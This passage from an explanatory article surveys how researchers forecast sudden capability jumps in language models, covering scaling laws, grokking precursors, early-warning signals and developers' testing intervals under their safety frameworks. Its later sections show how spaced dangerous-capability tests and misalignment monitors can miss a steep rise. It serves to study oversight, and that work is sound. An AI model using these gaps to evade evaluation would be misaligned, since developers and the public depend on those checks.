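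Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%. The second step also needs larger models than the first. When Gadre and colleagues left their 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error in the best of the average forecasts rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

They had also picked the 17 tasks from a list of 46 because a model with only 154 million parameters already beat chance on them by at least 10 points. This reduces noise but leaves out tasks where an ability appears only in larger models.

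Other forecasters fit an S-shaped curve to the score. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives one from the formula for exact-match scoring, with compute in place of model size. On the upper part of their curve, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. The lower part is nearly flat, so forecasters can learn little about where the rise will begin from small models that all score close to zero.

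### When the predicted loss is wrong

The first step is less reliable if the models in the fit are very small. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. They tried random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for each model size. With 4 combinations per size they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

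Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of hyperparameter combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have a 28% chance of including a good combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. A badly tuned small model's loss is too high, which distorts the slope of the curve.

Long extrapolations are risky even with good tuning. The floor L∞ has little effect on the loss of small models but dominates the loss of very large ones. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law to independent samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data, but their floors differed widely. Such errors matter most near a loss threshold like those Du and colleagues found, where a small error in the loss can change whether the forecast includes the ability.

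### Why single tasks stray from the loss

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks on Gadre's list. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores got worse as models improved, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or suddenly shot up. The 39% figure depends on the models as well as the tasks. Most of these models were small, and a task too hard for all of them will show no trend even if larger models would do well on it.

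The trends also changed with details of the experiment. A second study included ten of the tasks, and three behaved differently. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second, which used more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

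The choice of held-out text used to measure loss can change which training dataset appears better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web datasets, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models did better when the comparison was at equal loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better when it was at equal loss on computer code.

Loss is a better guide if the training data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities at equal loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. Two transformer designs they tested followed a common trend on several easy tasks. The rule may have exceptions, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially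 in ability. The rule is also more useful for comparing models than for forecasting, because a developer cannot use it to predict which abilities will come with a loss that no model has reached yet.

### The probabilities of wrong answers

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is also hard to forecast because one has to predict the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this problem through five model families and twelve benchmarks. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it gives each of the others 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option.

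Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much predictability is lost in scoring multiple-choice answers. For each question in a science test called ARC Challenge, they calculated how strongly the model's result correlated with training compute. For the probability of the correct option, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. When they divided this probability by the total for all the available options, the correlation was above 0.75 on only 40% of the questions. The correlations fell further when they scored the answers as right or wrong. The Brier score, a continuous metric that had removed some apparent jumps in earlier work, did not restore the lost correlation.

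Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem. In both cases above, the wrong options have an average probability of 0.2, but a test made up of questions like the first gives an accuracy of 100%, and a test made up of questions like the second gives 0%. A forecaster would need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. Such trends may exist, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for the same probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones vary by several orders of magnitude. Gadre and colleagues could still predict averages because they fitted the error rate directly, which works as long as the wrong options keep affecting the score in the same way.

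### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat score can also hide two opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks and sorted the questions by how well the smaller models did on them. As training compute grew, performance on the easy questions rose, fell and rose again, while performance on the hard ones fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled until performance on the easy questions began to rise again, after which the total score climbed steeply. On the exam questions of MMLU, the steep climb began at about 3·10^22 operations.

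One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models assigned the correct option a probability of only 18%, less than any other option. They assigned higher probability to options such as the one that would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but doesn't account for the negation does worse than guessing.

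Some of the pattern may come from sorting the questions by average score. If scores on individual questions drift up and down with compute, the questions with the lowest average over a range will include many whose scores dip in the middle of it. Their combined scores will trace a U, whatever caused the dips. But sorting cannot explain why the easy questions improved again beyond the threshold.

To forecast the rise from the two trends, Wu and Lo fitted one polynomial to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the threshold. They then averaged the two and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU this forecast turned upwards at about the right place, while an S-shaped curve fitted to the same models missed the rise. However, Wu and Lo knew the outcome when they made this forecast. They located the threshold using models on both sides of it, and chose the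 shapes of the polynomials after seeing the trends.

### Moving the onset within reach

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, had a different idea for tasks on which every available model is still guessing. Finetuning, which means further training on examples of one task, lets a weaker model do the task. The more examples it gets, the weaker it can be. Their method uses this shift:

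1. Take saved copies of a small model from different points in its training, all of which score near chance when they see only a few examples in the prompt.
2. Finetune each copy several times, with different numbers of examples D.
3. For each D, find the pretraining loss E at which the score starts to rise. The fitted curve is flat above E and a straight line below it.
4. Fit the onset as E = k·(log D)^a + c, where k, a and c are constants.
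5. Follow this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The value of E there is the predicted onset without finetuning.

In practice, Snell and colleagues fitted steps 3 and 4 together and gave more weight to small values of D, which are closest to the case being predicted. They used copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The four tasks were MMLU, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On all four, the predicted pretraining loss at onset was well within 0.1 of the true value.

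They then removed the later copies of the small model to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the forecast succeeded using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the onset. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

These factors are less impressive than they sound, because a forecast counted as successful if it missed the onset by no more than 0.1 in loss. At a loss of 2, the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues implies that a further drop of 0.1 takes almost three times the compute. A forecast could therefore count as successful even if its error, measured in compute, was nearly as large as the range it forecast over. Snell and colleagues contrast their factor of 4 with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on tasks where the smaller models already had some success.

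They also made one forecast that they could not check. Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would emerge in a larger model trained on the same data at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion.

Finetuning works here like a second control parameter. A physicist who cannot produce high pressures could measure the boiling point of water at several low pressures and extrapolate, which would give the right answer as long as the boiling point kept changing smoothly. Snell and colleagues do not know why finetuning moves the onset of an ability. It may speed up a change inside the model or only bring out an ability that is already there, so it is hard to know when the extrapolation is reliable. They expect the extrapolation to work less well for tasks that combine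 many skills.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces finetuning with hints. Small models that score zero on a benchmark get some questions right when given enough hints, and the score changes in a regular way with both the amount of hinting and the model's compute. The researchers fitted this relationship to only their three smallest models, set the amount of hinting to zero, and predicted the scores of larger models. A curve fitted only to the small models' scores without hints overestimated the larger models' scores.

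*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to learn the shape of the curve from the records of public models. The network predicts the rest of a model's accuracy curve from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for forecasts that used S-shaped curves. This low average error is weak evidence that the method can predict a jump, since most accuracy curves change little from one point to the next. In both of these tests, the larger or later models already existed, so neither was a forecast of an unknown outcome.

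### From a few hundred queries to a hundred thousand

A behaviour can also seem to appear suddenly because more people use the same model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a test of a few hundred queries to predict what a model will do over many thousands. For each test query, they estimated the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output, even if it had never done so. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that −log p for the worst query, the one with the highest p, falls roughly as a power of the number of queries n. They estimated that power from the ten queries with the highest p in the test.

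Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 10^(−6) and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 has p = 0.2% and the worst of 100,000 has p = 1.7%.

The main tests used versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 and queries that asked for dangerous information about chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some errors were so large that the average forecast was off by a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any useful answer.

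The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but people who want a harmful answer will change their approach until something works. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The method also extrapolates only to more queries of the same model, so it gives no forecast for a larger one.

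### What the solvable models add

Curve fitting can fail completely, as the binary perceptron shows. A curve fitted to the perceptron's error on smaller training sets would predict a continued slow decline and miss the drop to zero. Locating the drop requires knowing the form of the teacher and how the data are generated.

Nam and colleagues could forecast later skills in the parity model because they knew every skill and its frequency. Someone who knew only the loss could at best estimate how many skills a model has learned, but not which one it will learn next.

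When the skills' frequencies are unknown, small errors in early learning times cause large errors in the forecast. Suppose a model learns its most common skill at step 1,000 and the second at step 3,000. If the learning times follow a power law, the 20th skill should arrive at about step 115,000. If random variation moves the second skill to step 2,700 or 3,300, the forecast becomes about 73,000 or 174,000. Networks that differ only in their random seed can vary by more than that, so a forecast should give probabilities for a range of steps instead of a single step.

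For a narrow skill such as adding three-digit numbers, a developer could count the relevant examples in the training text and compare that count with the counts for skills that smaller models have already learned. This would be a fair test of the theory on a language model, but it would work less well for a skill that depends on others, such as writing a long program.

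## Warning signs inside a single training run

A developer can also watch a training run for precursors, which are internal structures or signals that appear before the ability they support. In Barak and colleagues' parity networks, the weights moved steadily while the loss stayed flat, so precursors may be detectable before the loss changes. A useful warning sign has to appear early enough to act on, and it should not appear when the ability isn't going to develop.

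### Measuring progress with a known mechanism

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. They found that it turns numbers into angles, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations. It does this at five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score that is roughly

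the sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

All five waves peak at the right answer. A single wave barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With five waves of equal strength, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right answer scores 5. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except these frequencies from the network's output, its loss fell by 70%, which is strong evidence that they had found the mechanism.

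They then defined two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms inside the network. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the mechanism improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed from the output, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

The network memorized its training examples in the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set). During the next 8,000, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution. The mechanism had therefore been forming for thousands of epochs before the network generalized.

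However, Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, so someone watching the run live would not have known which ones to keep. They also acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the change will come.

### Critical slowing down

Physics offers a more general warning sign, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism. A state that is gradually losing stability recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Physicists call this critical slowing down, and ecologists look for it in lakes, forests and fisheries. If the disturbances die away as e^(−λt), the recovery time is 1/λ, and the state is no longer stable when λ reaches 0. If random disturbances of constant strength keep arriving, the variance of the fluctuations is also proportional to 1/λ, and measurements taken a time s apart have a correlation of e^(−λs). When λ falls from 1 to 0.1, recovery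 time and variance grow tenfold, and the correlation between measurements one time unit apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that this slowing is a property of continuous transitions. At a first-order transition, the old state is still stable when the new one becomes more stable. The system slows down only near the point where the old state ceases to exist, and noise may push it out of that state long before then.

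*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) reports such escapes in small linear networks. One network started with only one of two features learned, and all training settings were kept fixed. It stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the second feature. A network with random starting weights learned both in about 10 epochs.

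The logarithm of the waiting time before escape grew in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, as the theory of noise-driven escape predicts. If the wait is 1,000 times the network's basic timescale, doubling the batch size makes it a million times that timescale. The stability of the old state does not change during the wait, so recovery time and variance should show no trend before the escape.

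Rising variance can also be a false alarm, because stronger noise raises it too. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes consider this a serious problem now that the climate is becoming more variable. Training runs could have the same problem, because developers routinely change the learning rate or batch size, and both affect the noise.

A training run can also be slow from the start. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyses a simple classifier that groks when its task lies near a critical point, where the overfitting and generalizing solutions exchange stability. The closer the task is to that point, the longer the classifier takes to generalize. This explains why some runs take much longer than others, but it does not predict how much longer a run in progress will take.

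Even a gradual loss of stability can go unnoticed. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that in simple ecological models, the usual warning signals may not appear before a collapse, depending on which variable one measures and how disturbances affect it. Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, measured how the climate recovered from hundreds of volcanic eruptions during the last ice age and found that the response did not change as abrupt warmings approached.

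### Signals from spectra and the shape of the loss

Many of the warning signs tried in neural networks are computed from the spectrum of a matrix, the list of numbers that describes how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. One is effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the matrix acts strongly. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), the effective rank of a network's weights started to fall only when test accuracy reached 95%, which was too late for a warning.

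*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) tracks a gap in the spectrum of recent weight updates. The gap shrank in all 12 runs that grokked and in 1 of 24 that did not. But 18 of those 24 had no weight decay, which makes them easy to tell apart from the runs that grokked. The one false alarm was among the other six. The paper also measures shrinkage by comparing the gap early in training with the gap after grokking, so it doesn't test whether the gap gives advance warning.

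Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, compares the spread of a network's internal representations with the width of the clusters they could be sorted into. When the ratio of spread to width passes 1, separate clusters begin to describe the representations better than a single one. In a grokking run, this happened within about 40 steps, thousands of steps before test accuracy began to rise. This early signal does not predict when accuracy will rise. The delay depended on weight decay, and halving the weight decay made the delay about 2.3 times as long. Without weight decay, none of three runs made the transition.

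Another signal, the commutator defect, measures how much the result of two training steps depends on their order, which reflects the curvature of the loss. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that the defect rose well before generalization on two language-like tasks, and that strengthening this order dependence made grokking come sooner. A companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), reports that the size of the defect separates tasks that grok from those that don't, but only in retrospect.

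The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. It measures how freely the weights can vary near a solution without raising the loss much. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Apart from logarithmic factors, V shrinks as ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient (unrelated to the recovery rate λ above). With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc and λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the region is a strip and λ = ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller reduces the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10.

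With n examples, Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lowest value of

n·loss + λ·ln n,

ignoring smaller terms. A solution whose loss is lower by 0.01 but whose λ is higher by 10 therefore takes over at about 9,100 examples. Like the binary perceptron's transition, this is a competition decided by the amount of data.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a 3-million-parameter language model. Brief plateaus in the λ curve divided training into five stages. In the first stage, the model learned which words follow which, and in the second it learned common phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth.

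The match is informative, but Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries by smoothing the complete curve after training. Theory also gives reason to doubt that λ can predict timing. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) argue that λ ranks the memorizing and generalizing solutions, while training dynamics determine when the network moves from one to the other.

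### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the most careful attempt at a forecast. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe wanted to forecast the ability to copy from earlier text, which relies on induction heads. An induction head needs a previous-token head, so Howe used the previous-token head as the precursor. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10.

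The networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Those whose alarms went off earlier tended to learn earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The alarms went off a median of 975 steps before the networks learned to copy, about 15% of the training time up to that point. A rule based on the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, had the same correlation but a lead of only 50 steps. That rule detected the change as it happened, so a high correlation alone does not show that a rule can forecast the change.

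Howe used half of the 30 seeds to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the transition fell inside it in all 15 of the other runs. This is more precise than a forecast based only on the setup, since the transitions in the 30 runs were spread over 1,750 steps.

Howe then publicly committed to the rule's prediction that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs. Copying appeared within that window in all 10 runs with a wider network and fewer repetitions, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new language of the same kind.

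The supposedly fixed delay between the alarm and emergence depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence, about 84%. Howe therefore changed the forecast to a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and emergence fell within it in all 5 runs of a third blind test at a new learning rate. The new rule adapts better to different settings but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the window is 1,375 steps wide, nearly as wide as the original spread between seeds.

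### A language in which the alarm fails

To measure false alarms, Howe also built networks that could not learn to copy. Ten of them trained on text without repetitions, and five had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15, but Howe had not expected the reason. The next token in this language depended only on the current one, so without repetitions a previous-token head would not have helped the networks, and they never formed one.

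Howe then altered the language so that the previous token also helped to predict the next one. In this version, previous-token heads are useful even if the network can never learn to copy. The simple alarm went off in all 10 runs where copying could not form. A second rule required the internal signal and an early improvement in copying at the same time. It gave no false alarms in those runs, and where copying did form, its median lead was 1,900 steps.

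This evidence comes from one author, who studied one ability in small models, and other researchers had already explained the mechanism. Howe also found the same order of events in public language models. A version of OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved early in training already had the previous-token head but could not yet copy. But all five public Pythia models Howe examined learned to copy at the same point in training, so Howe could not use them to test whether the precursor predicts differences between runs. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody knows a precursor.

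### How to score a warning

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, then look for it in copies of the model saved earlier in training. To test a warning sign properly, they would have to fix the rule for detecting it in advance, include runs in which the change in behaviour never happens, and report both the lead time and the false alarm rate.

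Howe's own grokking experiments show why the rule has to come first. A spectral signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning in earlier runs, but it raised false alarms on new ones and turned out to be responding mostly to changes Howe had made to the training procedure.

Studies of a monitor should report its lead time as well as its accuracy. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests an alarm for harmful behaviour that develops during further training. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the behaviour crossed the danger threshold, the alarm came first in 4, at the same step in 16 and later in 4, so the median lead was zero. Developers could use such an alarm to stop a run, but it would usually give them no time to prepare.

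Studying only runs that changed abruptly makes a warning signal look more reliable than it is. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations under constant conditions and picked out 266 that had collapsed by chance. Nothing was undermining the populations' stability, but variance and correlation often rose before these collapses because a chance series of steps towards the tipping point looks like slowing down.

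Choosing a threshold also means trading missed events against false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting one against the other for all possible thresholds. The tradeoff matters most when the event is rare. For example, if one run in 20 contains the event, an alarm that catches 90% of events and goes off in 5% of the runs without one will be false about half the time it goes off.

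Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many runs. Zero false alarms in 10 runs is still compatible with a true rate of 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a false alarm. A developer usually has only one run of its largest model, so the test runs have to use smaller models. Howe suggests creating these test runs by removing the data an ability needs or by changing the architecture so that the ability cannot form.

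## What the models offer to forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Several AI developers have promised to strengthen their safeguards as their models gain dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. They test their models at intervals to see how close they are to having these abilities. This works if an ability grows slowly enough for a test to detect it while it is still weak. If it rises steeply, one model can fail nearly every dangerous task and the next one tested can pass nearly all of them.

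### Thresholds and testing intervals at three companies

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company defined capability levels with safeguards for each, and committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Early rules also called for a sixfold safety margin between the tested model and the threshold.

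According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company revised these rules in October 2024. The new rules required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Effective compute includes gains in algorithmic efficiency, so using three times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient is a ninefold increase. The time limit had been three months, but Anthropic found that this made its teams test often instead of thoroughly.

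The same revision removed the sixfold buffer because nobody could predict with confidence how wide it had to be. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer and had relied on rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later. The safety of the tests therefore depended partly on the assumption that abilities would improve smoothly.

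Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it analyses that model within 30 days.

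How much effective compute grows in six months depends on the speed of progress. In one example in the policy, it grows ninefold in a year, or threefold in six months. If progress doubled in speed, it would grow ninefold in six months. The separate analyses partly make up for this, since they depend on what a model can do and not on the date.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit early warning system. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and assesses later versions if they have gained abilities that could undermine the case for their safety. For every critical level, it sets an alert threshold meant to be triggered before a model could reach that level between two assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. The framework does not quantify the margin between the alert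 threshold and the critical level.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release and any internal agent that substantially advances the frontier. It can also add a test during development if it forecasts a severe risk. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached the High or Critical level of capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

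In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and without a stated limit nobody can tell whether a margin is wide enough. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they predate the 2026 versions of the frameworks.

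### A rise that fits between two tests

The product of two weights, starting at 0.1% of its final strength, rises from 10% to 90% of that strength while training time grows by a factor of 1.9. A developer who tests it at time 3, in the units used earlier, measures a strength of 2%. If the next test comes after four times as much training, at time 12, the developer measures 99%.

If the rise is equally likely to begin anywhere on a logarithmic scale, tests a factor F apart miss all of it with probability

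1 − ln(1.93)/ln(F).

For F = 4 this is 52%. An alert set at a lower strength gives a warning only if a test happens to fall after the alert level is reached and before the ability becomes dangerous. If the alert trips at a strength of 20% and the ability becomes dangerous at 50%, training time grows by only 25% between the two.

| Training time grows between tests by a factor of | Chance that the whole rise falls between two tests | Chance that the alert trips before the danger level |
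|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 5% | 32% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 52% | 16% |
| 9 | 70% | 10% |

To be sure of a warning with tests a factor of 4 apart, the developer would have to set the alert at a strength of 0.56%. If strength equals the share of correct answers, a model at that level would more often than not get every question wrong on a 100-question test. Google allows for updating an alert threshold if a model has triggered it but is still distant from the critical level. People might misread a score of 0.56% as very distant from 50%, but in this example the model reaches 50% by the next test.

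These figures should not be used to set real testing intervals, mainly because a toy model's training time is not the same as a real model's effective compute. The factor of 1.9 describes one small network during a single run, whereas developers compare separate models that differ in size, data and algorithms. If a developer enlarges the model and the dataset in equal proportion, four times the compute means only twice the data. If the ability depends on the amount of data, the row for a factor of 2 then applies, and the chance of missing the whole rise drops from 52% to 5%. Nobody knows which conversion between training time and effective compute is right for any dangerous ability.

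The example also assumes a single skill, a test without noise, and testers who get the most out of the model. A smaller starting strength would make the rise steeper relative to the wait before it. An ability made up of many skills learned at different times would rise more gradually.

### Jumps and faster slopes in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's ratings of its own models have risen quickly. In June 2025 its models were approaching the High level in biology, and in February 2026 it first treated one as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and on expert assessments.

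OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra took control of the target program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. In trials led by experts, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack.

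None of this establishes a jump in the physicist's sense. A rating changes abruptly at a chosen threshold even if the underlying ability grows smoothly. An exploit also either works or doesn't, and a perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't measure how far a model's ability exceeds the test. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol may differ in many ways at once, so there is no single control parameter along which to look for a discontinuity. No one has shown that the change gets sharper in larger systems or found an internal quantity that changes with it.

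We cannot distinguish a one-time jump from faster progress using a single strong result. If Astra marked a one-time jump, later models should keep a constant lead over the earlier trend. If progress has become faster, the lead should keep growing. If Astra was an outlier, the lead should shrink.

For people who have to prepare safeguards, the difference between a sharp transition and a steep but smooth rise may matter less than the time available, because either could cause the same rush. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first announcement about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and later said that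 it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks.

### Where the theory can improve testing

The solvable models give evaluators a reason to measure the parts of an ability separately. When an ability depends on the product of its parts, improving one part has almost no visible effect while another is missing, as with the two attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. An evaluator can supply the missing parts and test only the remaining one. ExploitBench does something like this by giving the model a known flaw and testing only whether it can exploit it. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages and tests a model's knowledge of each. Scores on single stages can show progress while models still rarely succeed at all five together.

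Evaluators were already scoring tasks stage by stage without statistical physics, but the theory gives a reason to extend the practice. Testers can use stage scores to anticipate a steep rise in performance on the whole task only if the stages themselves improve gradually. If a stage depends on a mechanism that forms abruptly, they also have to look for the parts of that mechanism.

In these models, whether a safety margin is adequate depends on how the interval between tests compares with the width of the rise, not on how far the current score is from the danger level. For a rise like that of the two weights, more frequent tests and a lower alert level both help. For a first-order jump like the binary perceptron's, an alert set just below the danger level is unreliable, because the score may never pass through the values in between. A developer would then need a precursor of the jump, or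 safeguards that are ready before the ability appears. OpenAI plans to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

Nobody knows how steeply a dangerous ability will rise in a frontier model, but developers can measure how steeply harmless, related abilities rose in earlier models and treat the steepest rise as a warning. This would be a rough guide, though better than assuming that the next ability will rise as gradually as the average one.

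The theory's best-supported lesson is that a smooth loss curve does not show that dangerous abilities will emerge gradually. In the parity model, the total loss follows a power law even though individual skills appear abruptly, one after another. Developers already test abilities directly instead of relying on the loss, but an index of many benchmarks, or a general impression that models have improved smoothly so far, can mislead in the same way. A record of gradual rises in individual dangerous abilities would be much better evidence.

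### Where it falls short

No one has found an order parameter for skill at cyberattacks. The skill combines reading code, planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes, and there is no teacher network to compare with. Anthropic has had a similar problem with the ability to automate AI research. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out its threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Under its current policy, the threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or if overall capabilities advance twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automated research. The second condition tests for a change in the rate of progress. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to make measurable.

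A forecast may not need a complete order parameter. Howe's alarm used a single attention score and gave useful warning of copying in small transformers. But researchers already understood how transformers copy, and they have no comparable account of how a model breaks into a computer. The theory of separate skills predicts that an ability with so many components should rise gradually, which would be reassuring only if models acquire the components at different times. If several components depend on the same missing skill, they could all become useful at once.

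Two further objections concern data. A developer trains too few very large models to check whether a change sharpens with size, and it rarely knows how often the relevant skills occur in its training data. Smaller models and saved copies from one run can provide more data points. Google, for example, checks various versions of a model for significant changes in ability after each round of post-training. For a narrow skill, a developer can also count the relevant examples in its training data. Neither remedy helps much with hacking, which combines many skills, some of which small models may lack entirely.

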